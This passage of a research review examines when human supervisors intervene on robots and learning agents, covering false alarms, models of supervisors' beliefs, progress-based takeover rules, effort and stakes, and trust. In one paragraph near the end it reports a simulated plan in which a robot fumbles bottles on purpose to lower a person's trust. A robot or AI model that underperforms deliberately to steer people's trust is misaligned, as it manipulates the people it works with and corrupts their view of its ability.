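In the last phase, teams of vehicles travelled back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. A vehicle detected an obstacle and steered round it 80% of the time. Otherwise it drove straight on. Participants had to judge from a vehicle's movement whether it had detected the obstacle. They could remove an obstacle by clicking on it, but a new one then appeared elsewhere. A crash lost as many points as a completed trip earned, and a removal lost half as many. Ignoring any risk from the new obstacle, a click was worthwhile only if a crash was more likely than not.

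A supervisor who removes an obstacle, rather than stopping the vehicle or taking control, must also decide when to act. The supervisor can wait longer, though, because removing the obstacle works even when the vehicle can no longer turn away.

The three teams differed in where a vehicle began to avoid an obstacle it had detected. The "standard" team turned at the edge of the true safe set, the last point at which a vehicle could still avoid the obstacle. The "learned" team turned at the boundary the researchers had estimated for that participant. The "conservative" team used the true dynamics but treated each obstacle as twice its real size. Every participant worked with all three possible pairs of teams, in a balanced order and on different layouts. A removal counted as a false alarm if every nearby vehicle had already detected the obstacle.

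| Team | False alarms per trial | Relative to standard team | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The learned team caused 42% fewer false alarms than the standard team, a statistically significant reduction (p = 0.0328). The predictions came from the second phase, in which participants intervened 440 times. Of these interventions, 397 took place inside the true safe set, where a standard vehicle would not yet have begun to turn. Only 115 of those (29%) took place where a conservative vehicle would not yet have begun to turn either. The prediction for the learned team was a weaker test because its vehicles turned at the person's average boundary, so about half of the earlier interventions had to fall on each side of it.

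That design choice also limited the learned team's performance, because a vehicle that turns exactly at a supervisor's average boundary will still alarm her about half the time. McPherson and colleagues calculate that turning two standard deviations earlier would have avoided more than 97% of the recorded interventions, but they did not test this.

These results show that vehicles cause fewer false alarms when they turn earlier. They are much weaker evidence that knowing the individual supervisor's beliefs helps. The conservative team, which ignored those beliefs, had the fewest false alarms, although the difference from the learned team was not significant. For nine of the 11 participants in the analysis, the learned vehicles took shorter detours than the conservative ones, so personalising may save distance. But participants showed no preference for the learned vehicles, and they did not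 trust the learned team significantly more than the standard one (p = 0.21). A sharper test would give each supervisor a team fitted to someone else's beliefs. If false alarms stayed as low, the benefit would come from caution alone.

### Wrong beliefs or comfortable margins

Even a good fit doesn't show that the supervisors were mistaken about the robot, because the estimate of "believed" agility would also be low if they knew it could turn hard but preferred gentle turns. Three of the 11 learned safe sets resembled the standard one, three resembled the conservative one, and five implied early, gradual turns. McPherson and colleagues read this last pattern as a preference for gradual turns. All the participants had also just spent a minute finding out how hard the robot could turn.

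The margin μ is just as ambiguous. In Gao and colleagues' experiment on comfort, 29 of the 41 participants said afterwards that the sound of the approaching robot had influenced when they stopped it. The sound of footsteps is a poor indicator of whether a robot can stop in time, and the safe-set model can only count its effect as extra margin or as random error. If people let a quieter robot come closer before stopping it, fitting new dynamics would be the wrong remedy for false alarms.

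A second measure of supervisors' beliefs would help test whether a wrong mental model explains their interventions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) presents an algorithm that uses people's control mistakes to infer how they think a system moves, and supports it with simulations and a small user study. For example, someone who thinks a vehicle turns more slowly than it does will start steering too soon. If the turn rate inferred from her driving also predicted where she intervened as a supervisor, that would be strong evidence of a wrong mental model. McPherson and colleagues had their participants drive before supervising but used only the interventions to estimate beliefs.

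Later work also casts doubt on whether people simulate a robot's movement in such detail. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, showed 22 people short clips of a robot and another agent moving, either on a highway or among obstacles. After five to seven time steps, participants predicted the robot's next three moves from several starting positions. The researchers compared these predictions with those of two models trained on the same data. One model sorted the robot's behaviour into a few categories, such as staying in lane or merging left, and the other described it on a continuous scale. The model with categories matched people's predictions significantly better in both settings.

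Neither computer model was a physical simulation of the kind McPherson and colleagues have in mind, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to intervene. Still, coarse prediction would explain many false alarms even if supervisors made no error about turning circles. A vehicle that has detected an obstacle but has not yet begun to turn looks the same as one that is "going straight", and a supervisor who extends that pattern will expect a crash. Turning early, by almost any amount, would move the vehicle into a different category, which could be why the conservative team did so well despite knowing nothing about its supervisors.

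### What people expect the robot to do

A supervisor's mental model includes the robot's likely behaviour as well as its physical abilities. *MILE* includes the supervisor's expectations about that behaviour in its formula for interventions, and the experienced operators in Jiang and colleagues' study relied on such expectations when they gave a stuck robot more time. Supervisors who have seen a robot do well should therefore be more patient with it and raise fewer false alarms.

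In an experiment with a robot arm, supervisors did the reverse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people from a university community to watch the arm try to place coloured shapes into matching holes, 64 times each. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants could grab the arm and redirect it whenever and however they chose. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more for each success, but the robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received full pay.

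People corrected the competent arm in 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent arm. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent arm and leave it alone. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent arm's mistakes and 11.3% of the incompetent arm's. On average, each supervisor had nearly five false alarms and less than one miss with the competent arm, and hardly any false alarms and about five misses with the incompetent one.

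The timing of corrections followed the same pattern for the two styles of movement that did not disguise where the arm was heading. People corrected the competent arm when about 15% of its path remained, and the incompetent arm when less than 5% remained. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

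This explanation came after the results, and there are others. Supervisors of the incompetent arm had 48 failures each to correct by hand, so some may have let mistakes pass to save effort. False alarms with the competent arm averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between people, so a few eager supervisors probably made a large share of them. The mistakes were also only misplaced shapes, which endangered no one. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with any account in which false alarms come only from underrating a robot, because the arm's physical abilities were the same in both groups and the group that had seen more successes interrupted it needlessly more often.

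### When supervisors overestimate the robot

McPherson and colleagues assume that a supervisor may be too cautious but never too relaxed. In their model, she always intervenes before the robot leaves the true safe set, apart from random errors. When they estimate her beliefs, they therefore assume that she does not overestimate the robot's agility.

The braking example shows what happens if she does. Suppose she believes the robot brakes at 4 m/s², twice its real rate, and still adds a margin of 0.5 metres. At 2 metres per second, she expects it to need 0.5 metres to stop and intervenes at 1 metre, which is just in time. At 3 metres per second, the robot needs 2.25 metres, but she waits until it is 1.63 metres away. If her intervention only applies the robot's own brakes, it hits the wall at about 1.6 metres per second. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed but her margin stays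 the same, so a habit that worked at low speed makes her intervene too late at a higher one.

The user study can't show how often people overestimate the vehicle, because the researchers excluded anyone whose learned safe set extended beyond the true one. They recruited 12 people and analysed 11, which suggests that they excluded one person for this reason. Even so, in 43 of the 440 cases, the supervisor intervened after the point at which the vehicle's sharpest turn would have missed the obstacle. These cases don't prove that anyone overestimated the vehicle, because a supervisor with correct beliefs and a thin margin will sometimes be late through random error. But the noise-free version of the model is too optimistic, since such cases can't occur in it.

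The assumption is doubtful outside the laboratory. Psychologists who study driving have repeatedly found that people overestimate how much speed a fast car can lose in a given distance. A supervisor who makes the same error with robots would be most likely to intervene late when the robot is moving fastest, which is also when it does the most damage.

People can overestimate both what a machine will do and how hard it can brake. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders to keep watching. Victor and colleagues conclude that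 these drivers saw the threat but did not understand that they needed to act.

The safe-set model can't explain this kind of miss. A supervisor who follows its rule acts when she thinks the car is running out of space to brake, whether or not she expects the automation to brake for her. To account for the drivers who crashed, the model would also have to include the supervisor's belief about whether the car has detected the obstacle and will respond. That belief matters for false alarms too, because a supervisor who knew that the robot had detected the wall would have no reason to step in at 2.5 metres.

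## Do people step in because of danger or because the agent is getting nowhere?

The models described so far assume that a supervisor intervenes because she expects a collision. Operators who train robot arms also take over when they expect no collision. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the situations in which an arm needs help under HIL-SERL, a training method that lets an operator take over at any time. The arm may oscillate around one spot with ever smaller movements, or keep moving away from its target because it has learned a wrong estimate of value. It may be about to run into an obstacle, or it may get stuck against the object it is handling. Of these, only the obstacle is plainly a danger. The list comes from the researchers' own experience with the method, and they do not report how often each situation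 arises.

Taking over from a robot that is harmlessly stuck always counts as a false alarm under the definition used so far, even when the supervisor has a good reason.

The best data on this come from the simulated-arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. All eight participants had controlled robots remotely before. The tasks involved lifting, moving or assembling objects, and HIL-SERL trained the arm. Participants watched one camera view of the workspace and another centred on the gripper, and took over with a 3D mouse. The arm's starting position and the goal stayed the same throughout each task. The study recorded about 2,000 episodes, totalling 200,000 steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

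### One bad action or several wasted steps

Researchers often test learning algorithms with simulated supervisors, which need a rule for when to intervene. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule in which the supervisor compares the value of the robot's next action with the value of the action she would have chosen. If the robot's action is worse by more than a set amount, she intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise she intervenes with the remaining probability, here 0.05. Nothing that happened earlier in the episode affects her decision.

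This rule had little support as a description of how people behave. Luo and colleagues concede that it "may not be fully representative of real human behavior", and they then had an expert user supervise a real arm. After 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a tight hole every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of attempts. These results show that a robot can learn from one skilled person's interventions, but not that the person's timing followed the rule.

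To study when people took over, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated the value of every recorded state and action from each task's reference policy, which they had trained until it stopped improving. They then divided the value of the arm's chosen action by the value of the best available action. This ratio was almost the same at moments when people took over as at other moments. The researchers could use state value to distinguish takeovers from other moments much better when they measured how it had changed over the preceding steps. Before takeovers, it had typically levelled off or fallen. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task.

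The ratios are similar partly because the study used a discount factor of 0.99, so an action that wastes one step lowers the value by only 1%. The ratio is then 0.99 for a wasted step and 1 for a perfect one, a difference that errors in the estimated values could easily hide. Nine wasted steps in a row produce a noticeable drop. People may well have noticed each poor action and waited for several before taking over.

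### A rule based on recent progress

The researchers turned their finding into a rule for simulated supervisors:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

V(s_t) is the value of the current state and V(s_{t−k}) the value k steps earlier. The supervisor compares the change over this window with a threshold δ. She takes over with probability α if the change falls short of the threshold and with a lower probability β if it doesn't. (This α is a probability and has nothing to do with the worriedness in Poletti and colleagues' formula.)

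In an invented example, an arm carries a can to a bin, gets stuck three steps short of finishing, and then drops the can. Reward comes only at the end and the discount factor is 0.9, so the value is 0.9 raised to the number of steps left. The window is three steps, α is 0.6 and β is 0.05. The last two columns compare two thresholds.

| Step | Steps still needed | Value | Change over three steps | Chance of takeover, δ = 0.05 | Chance of takeover, δ = −0.158 |
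|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.53 | | | |
| 1 | 5 | 0.59 | | | |
| 2 | 4 | 0.66 | | | |
| 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the threshold at 0.05, the supervisor becomes likely to take over at step 6, once the arm has gone three steps without progress, whereas at −0.158 she waits until the arm has dropped the can. Under Luo and colleagues' rule, a supervisor who tolerates gaps of up to 0.1 would let the arm hover forever, because each idle action is only 0.07 worse than the best one. She would react at once if the arm let go of the can, which is 0.25 worse than the best action.

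A threshold of −0.158 with a window of nine steps fitted the human data best. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose a single setting for all participants and tasks. The fitted rule doesn't match their summary that people intervene when progress stalls, because an arm that stands still has a change in value of zero, which is above the threshold. If value behaves as the researchers assume, even an arm that retreats from its goal at full speed for nine steps loses less than 0.09, so a loss of 0.158 requires a setback such as dropping the object.

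Slow human reactions could also explain the data. Robot arms of this kind typically receive 10 to 20 commands per second, so nine steps last roughly half a second to a second. A person needs about that long to notice a slip and take hold of the controls. If someone reacts to one terrible action half a second late, the arm's current action looks normal at the moment of takeover and its value has just dropped, which is the pattern in the data. Teegavarapu and colleagues call human timing non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the recent past and not only on the current state and action. Pronovost and colleagues give human reaction delay as an example of a non-Markovian strategy, so dependence on the past is not enough to show that people track progress.

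The progress rule resembles Tennenholtz and colleagues' model, but with lost value instead of recent costs. In both, the supervisor reacts to what the agent has just done, whereas Poletti and colleagues' supervisor looks ahead.

### How much of the timing the rule predicts

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the progress rule with the single-bad-action rule and with guessing at random as often as people intervened. They did not include the probit model of takeovers from *MILE*. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that people made, and recall is the share of people's interventions that the rule predicted. For random guessing, both equal the human intervention rate, so that rate was about 8.4% of steps. The last two columns of the table show what the scores mean for 1,000 steps, about 84 of which would be interventions at that rate.

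| Rule | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged per 1,000 | Interventions caught, of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Single bad action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Chance | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

The progress rule predicts interventions best, but most of their timing remains unpredicted. People left the arm alone at more than four in five of the steps it flags, and it misses about two in five interventions. The researchers tuned it to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Its score works out at 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the single-bad-action rule. Predicting an intervention at every step would score 0.15, so the single-bad-action rule is only slightly better than that.

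The rule flags 29% of steps, which is a lot for a threshold meant to pick out only setbacks. The estimated values probably fluctuate between steps. They also come from a reference policy that may prefer a different way of doing the task. If that policy has learned to grasp an object from the left, an arm approaching from the right can seem to be getting further from completing the task, even though the person watching sees nothing wrong.

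It is also unclear what the test counted as an intervention. An average episode lasted about 100 steps, so if only the beginning of each takeover counted, people would have taken over about eight times per episode. The test probably also included steps during takeovers. That matters because people often steered badly. By the reference policy's estimate, 83% of takeover segments made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30% left the arm further from finishing. Part of the progress rule's score may therefore come from detecting clumsy human steering rather than predicting when people would step in.

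The comparison may also be unfair. The paper describes both the tuning data and the scoring data as "held-out" without making clear that they were separate. It also describes a search for the best settings of the progress rule but not of the single-bad-action rule. However, the progress rule has only two settings and was tuned on so much data that tuning is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

### Matching a ranking of algorithms

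In a second test, Teegavarapu and colleagues examined whether the progress rule could replace people when researchers compare learning algorithms. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two of the tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors that differed only in when they intervened. The progress rule produced the same ranking as the human supervisors, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two rules matched the human ranking less closely. The single-bad-action rule, for instance, favoured an algorithm that learns by imitating corrections.

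The correlation rests on only six ranks, and swapping two neighbours would have lowered it to 0.94. Two of the algorithms failed to learn in the time allowed when people supervised them, so their order relative to each other may be luck. Two of the others were versions of the researchers' own method. Another four participants might have produced a slightly different ranking. A random ordering would match perfectly only once in 720 attempts, but beating chance is weak evidence here, because good algorithms should rank above bad ones under any supervisor that helps at roughly the right times.

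An exact match would also not show that the rule times takeovers correctly. The rule could mistime every takeover by several seconds and still produce the same ranking if the algorithms learned roughly equally well from the mistimed takeovers.

Engineers have used similar rules in systems that replace the human supervisor. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes one that takes over when the estimated value has stagnated for a while. The system of Liu and colleagues follows a recorded demonstration and treats the arm as stuck if it has advanced less than 5 millimetres along part of the recording in 20 steps. On five of six tasks, their arm needed no more training time to reach 100% success than an arm with a human supervisor. Such a rule can evidently work well for training, whether or not human supervisors follow it themselves.

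### What the participants were looking for

The most serious problem with the study is its instructions. Participants were told to intervene when they judged the arm's behaviour to be "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress", and the analysis then found that they had intervened after poor progress. They had also learned an intervention procedure based on HIL-SERL. The paper that introduced this method, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls intervention crucial when the robot reaches an unrecoverable or undesirable state or gets stuck in a local optimum. It adds that robots improve faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets them explore.

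An experiment on ratings shows how much such wording can matter. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, showed online participants recordings of a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated how much of the task was complete, from 0 to 100, and another 18 rated the robot's performance on the same scale. When the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, but still made the tea, the final ratings averaged 89 for progress and 63 for performance. For a flawless run they were 92 and 95. In another recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. The final ratings were 23 for progress and 91 for performance, because people were by then judging the later movements in isolation.

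Nobody in that experiment could intervene, but a supervisor asked about progress would probably let the harmless slip pass and stop the robot that carried on without a cup. A supervisor asked about the quality of the robot's movements might do the reverse.

The tasks also gave people little to fear, because a simulated arm can't break anything or hurt anyone. The reference policy's value measured only success at the task, so an intervention prompted by a dangerous movement would have shown up in the analysis only if the movement also set the task back.

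### Parents who take over

Parents also watch a learner and decide whether to step in. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models this decision mathematically and compares the model with the behaviour of 60 parents.

In the model, a child attempts a task once per second and succeeds each time with a probability p that the parent doesn't know. The parent's belief about p has two parameters, a and b, and her best estimate is a/(a + b). Each failure adds 1 to b, so the estimate falls. Waiting costs c per second, which covers lost time and frustration. If the child succeeds alone, the reward is R. If the parent takes over, the task gets done for a smaller reward T, because the child has missed a chance to learn. The value of waiting one more second is

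−c + p̂·R + (1 − p̂)·V_next

where p̂ is the parent's current estimate and V_next is the value of the situation after another failure. She takes over when this is less than T. Shachnai and colleagues solve the problem by starting from a distant moment at which the parent is sure to take over and working backwards. Because each failure makes success look less likely, the solution comes down to a simple comparison. The parent should take over as soon as

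p̂·(R − T) < c

Suppose a parent starts with a = 1 and b = 4, so she thinks the child has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt. If R − T is 1 and she loses 0.05 for each second she waits, she takes over after 16 failures. If she is in a hurry and loses twice as much per second, she takes over after 6. If she isn't in a hurry but cares twice as much about the child succeeding alone, she takes over after 36.

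The parents in the experiment were visiting a children's museum with their four- or five-year-olds. The children had to put on hockey clothes, which took 11 steps, such as fastening a strap on a shin guard. An experimenter presented this as preparation for a game and gave each parent a note with a "Fun Fact" about dressing. Half of the parents read about how dressing teaches children life skills, and the others read about how dressing up improves a museum visit. The researchers recorded which steps the parents completed for their children. They measured the difficulty of each step by timing 20 other children who did it alone.

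Parents took over more on steps that took children longer, and more when they considered their child less capable of dressing. They took over less if their note mentioned life skills. Parents who doubted their child's ability took over clearly more on harder steps, but difficulty had no detectable effect among confident parents. The model reproduced these patterns, while versions that left out either the parent's belief or the difficulty of each step did not.

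The evidence for the model's account of timing is weaker. The researchers analysed whether a parent took over a step, not how many seconds she waited, so they did not directly test the falling estimate that is central to the model. Parents rated their child's ability only after the dressing, and having just fastened most of the straps could have lowered the rating. The fitted numbers are also hard to take literally. The note about life skills multiplies the value of a child's success by 21. If a step takes children 20 seconds on average, a parent who rates her child 5 out of 5 starts out expecting a 1 in 20 chance of success per second, while one who rates her child 4 starts out expecting 1 in 400.

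Unlike the robot study, though, this experiment shows that slowness can prompt people to take over without any instruction to look for it. Nobody told the parents to step in when progress was slow, and the hockey clothes posed no danger, yet slower steps led to more takeovers. But a short note was enough to change how often parents took over, which makes the wording of the robot study's instructions look even more important.

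Teegavarapu and colleagues cite the parental model in support of their rule, but the two make different predictions. The rule uses only the last nine steps, so it gives the same chance of a takeover after one second without progress as after a minute. In the model, a parent becomes less patient with every failure. She also holds back when she wants the child to learn, and someone training a robot has the same reason to let it struggle.

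Supervisors of robots don't always treat a weak learner as parents do. In the experiment that compared a competent robot arm with an incompetent one, people corrected the competent arm earlier and let more of the incompetent arm's mistakes pass. Under the parental model, low expectations should lead to more takeovers. Parents may differ because they want the child dressed, whereas participants in a laboratory can leave a shape in the wrong hole.

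### When danger and lack of progress point different ways

Each study gave people essentially one reason to intervene. Poletti and colleagues' volunteers watched an agent that drove to its goal as fast as it could, and its visible fault was crossing hazards. The arm that Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants supervised could do no harm, and its main fault was failing at its task. The difference between the results could come entirely from the tasks and instructions. The same person might well have stepped in because of danger in the first study and because of lack of progress in the second.

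Danger and lack of progress also overlap. If falling off a ledge would end the episode, a robot's expected future reward drops as it slides towards the ledge. A supervisor who watches only its progress would therefore also intervene, though perhaps later than one who watches for danger. To tell which rule a supervisor follows, researchers need situations in which the two rules would lead to different decisions.

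| What the small robot is doing | Would a supervisor who watches only for danger intervene? | Would a supervisor who watches only progress intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Circling on open floor, far from any hazard | No | Yes |
| Taking a short cut to the goal across a hazard | Yes | No |
| Driving away from the goal and into a hazard | Yes | Yes |
| Driving to the goal over open floor | No | No |

People who train robots from interventions alone are familiar with the case in the top row. In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor of a simulated lunar lander intervenes only when the lander descends too fast near the ground, so it can avoid every intervention by never coming down.

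No published study seems to have put people in all four situations with neutral instructions. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used a similar method in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. They let people physically correct a robot arm whenever they liked, and trained a model to predict when they would do so from seven features of the arm's movement. These include its distance from the goal, how directly it is heading there, and how well it matches the movement a person might expect. Removing features one at a time shows which ones help predict the timing. None of the seven measures danger, so the comparison can distinguish between kinds of poor performance but can't weigh them against risk.

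People may not distinguish between danger and lack of progress. One novice in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues said they intervened because the robot "was stuck near a wall". A robot stuck near a wall has stopped making progress and may also be about to damage itself, and the remark doesn't show which of these concerned the novice.

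## How do stakes, effort and trust change the decision?

Whether a supervisor fears a collision or has grown tired of waiting, stepping in costs her something. She may have to reset the robot, give up a half-finished episode or do the job herself. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing that cost against the harm she would prevent. If the agent will cause a loss L with probability p unless she stops it, and stopping it costs C, she should stop it when

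p · L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

Stopping an agent is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above C/L. Suppose a robot is reaching past a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter, and stopping it would delay the supervisor by two minutes. If the jar is glass and breaks, she will need 12 minutes to clear up, so she should stop the robot when the chance of an accident is above 2/12, or about 17%. If the jar is plastic, she will need only four minutes, so the threshold is 50%. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the robot will knock the jar over, she should stop it for the glass jar but let it carry on for the plastic one.

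A supervisor who follows this rule perfectly will still raise many false alarms, because in three out of four cases like this one the glass jar would have survived. A high false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement unless we also know what was at stake.

The rule assumes that a stop always prevents the harm. If stopping works only half the time, perhaps because the robot needs room to brake, the threshold doubles. The rule also treats the decision as a single choice. A supervisor who can wait another second and still stop the robot in time will often do better to wait, because she can then see where the arm is going.

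### The effort of taking over

Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of takeovers in *MILE* rests on the same comparison. The supervisor thinks of the action she would take herself and compares it with what she expects the robot to do. She has to rely on expectation because a moving robot can't show her each action before performing it. If her own choice in state s would be action a, the probability that she takes over is

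P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the supervisor expects after action a in state s. The robot's action is a′, and E averages over the actions she thinks it might choose. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which makes this a probit model. The probability that she takes over is 0.5 when the benefit of doing so equals the effort, and it approaches 1 as the benefit grows.

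The glass and plastic jars are Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, but the numbers here are invented. A 25% chance of losing 12 minutes with the glass jar is an expected loss of 3 minutes, and a 25% chance of losing 4 minutes with the plastic one is an expected loss of 1. If the supervisor's own action would certainly spare the jar, these are the advantages of taking over. With c at 2, she takes over with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, for the glass jar and Φ(−1), or 0.16, for the plastic one. Under the ideal rule, she would always take over for the glass jar and never for the plastic one. The probit model keeps the same threshold but adds random error.

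She is less likely to take over when doing so takes more effort. If the controls are across the room and c rises to 4, the probability that she takes over falls to 16% for the glass jar and 0.1% for the plastic one. If taking over takes no effort, she does it almost every time for the glass jar and 84% of the time for the plastic one.

Korkmaz and Bıyık can fit the model without anyone writing down the rewards, because they assume that the supervisor chooses better actions exponentially more often. A difference in value then equals a difference in the logarithm of probability. An advantage of 3, for example, means she would choose her own action about 20 times as often as the robot's. Their algorithm uses the record of when she did and didn't take over to estimate how she would act and what she expects the robot to do. It treats each step at which she leaves the robot alone as a sign that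 the action she expected from it seemed good enough.

In the human study, ten participants supervised a robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a wooden box. They first watched three runs of the arm, which had learned from 120 human demonstrations but could not yet complete the task. Nobody told them how often to intervene. Each supervised five episodes, then five more rounds of two episodes, with retraining after every round. The researchers compared the model's predictions of takeovers with those of a neural network trained on the earlier rounds and a rule that always predicts no takeover.

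The model predicted takeovers better than both. People intervened 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no takeover" would be right 60–70% of the time. The paper shows the model's accuracy only in a chart. The neural network was a weak baseline because it had only a few episodes to learn from.

The study also left parts of the formula untested, because it varied neither the stakes nor the effort of taking over. A block that misses its hole breaks nothing, so the stakes were low. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, and in their simulations they adjusted it to keep interventions below 30%. For the real arm, they used a c of 70 and widened the random error to a standard deviation of 100. At those settings, the model gives about a 24% chance that someone takes over at any step, even when the arm's expected action is as good as their own. Because c was chosen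 to make the model work, its value is little evidence of how much effort people will put up with.

Korkmaz and Bıyık name two other limitations. The model uses only the current state, so it can't represent a supervisor who waits to see whether the arm recovers. It also assumes that the supervisor's understanding of the robot's policy is accurate.

### Who picks up the wine glass?

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) varied the stakes and measured trust within one task. A robot clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When it starts to reach for an object, the person can pick the object up instead or let the robot try. Stepping in always scores 0 points, and the researchers told participants what the other outcomes were worth.

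The fourth column of the table gives the break-even threshold under the ideal rule. Stepping in for the glass gives up a possible 3 points, so C is 3. A failure is 12 points worse than a success, so L is 12 and the threshold is 25%. The last two columns apply the formula that Chen and colleagues used for human choices. In it, the probability of letting the robot try is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is the score the person expects if the robot tries.

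| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of failure above which stepping in pays | Chance of stepping in if she gives the robot a 90% chance of success | Chance of stepping in if she gives it 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | Never pays | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 25% | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Doubt about the robot barely changes what the person does about a bottle, but it determines what they do about the glass. If people behave like this, trust should matter most when the stakes are highest.

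Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to the choices of 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 after every object. The robot always succeeded in one session and often failed in the other. The researchers compared a version of the model in which a person's belief about the robot's chance of success stayed fixed for each object with one in which it rose and fell with trust. The version with trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40.

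The version with trust is only narrowly better once its extra parameters are counted. The Akaike information criterion, a common measure for comparing models, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter. The version with trust has at least three more, which removes almost all of its lead. The formula also makes an odd prediction when trust is complete: someone certain that the robot will succeed would still step in for 27% of bottles but only 5% of wine glasses, because a bottle earns so little. In the experiments that followed, people let the robot take the bottles even when they trusted it little.

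Those experiments tested whether early successes make people less likely to intervene. The robot now succeeded every time it tried. It began with the wine glass and ended with the bottles for half of the participants, and did the reverse for the rest. Among 201 online participants, starting with the bottles reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With 20 people and a real robot, interventions fell to zero for the can and by 71% for the glass. Since each group had ten people and each person faced one glass, the 71% must be a fall from seven people to two. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the online result is stronger evidence.

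The evidence that trust caused the reduction is indirect. Average trust ratings over the whole task didn't differ significantly between the two orders. Chen and colleagues suggest that successes raise trust more when they come early, so that an early success with the glass or can made up for the extra interventions. People who had already let the robot take three bottles may simply have got used to letting it work. Every online participant received one dollar however many points they lost, so breaking a glass didn't reduce their pay.

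Distrust can sustain itself, because a person who steps in and takes the glass herself doesn't find out whether the robot could have managed it. In the ratings, trust rose when people let the robot try and it succeeded, but stayed level or fell slightly when they stepped in.

People can also trust a robot too much. Chen and colleagues calculated what the robot should do if it would drop the glass nine times out of ten and success with a bottle was worth little. It should reach for the can first, to see whether the person steps in. If she doesn't, it should fumble the bottles on purpose, so that she trusts it less and takes the glass herself. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that kept trust as high as possible. The simulated people followed the fitted model, and the researchers didn't test the plan on real people.

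### When the agent has changed since she last looked

Chen and colleagues' model treats the robot's ability as fixed, a limitation they acknowledge. Training changes that ability, and a supervisor may take a while to update their opinion of it.

Suppose a supervisor judges a robot's failure rate by everything she has seen it do. It fails in eight of its first 20 attempts, and then training cures the fault completely. After n more successes, she estimates the chance of failure at 8/(20 + n). Her estimate falls to 25%, the break-even point for the wine glass, after 12 successes, and to 17%, the break-even point for the glass jar, after 28. The more there is to lose, the longer she keeps stopping a robot that no longer needs to be stopped. If she steps in every time, she sees no successes and her estimate never falls, which is a good reason to let a retrained robot start with the bottles.

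An update can also make a policy worse. If the robot succeeds 20 times and then starts to fail in 40% of its attempts, the supervisor's estimate of its failure rate won't reach 25% until it has made about 33 more attempts, 13 of them failures. Real people probably react faster. In Chen and colleagues' data, a failure reduced trust in the robot more when trust had been high.

People's standards may shift along with their estimates. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted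 route. Participants responded to each step with a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

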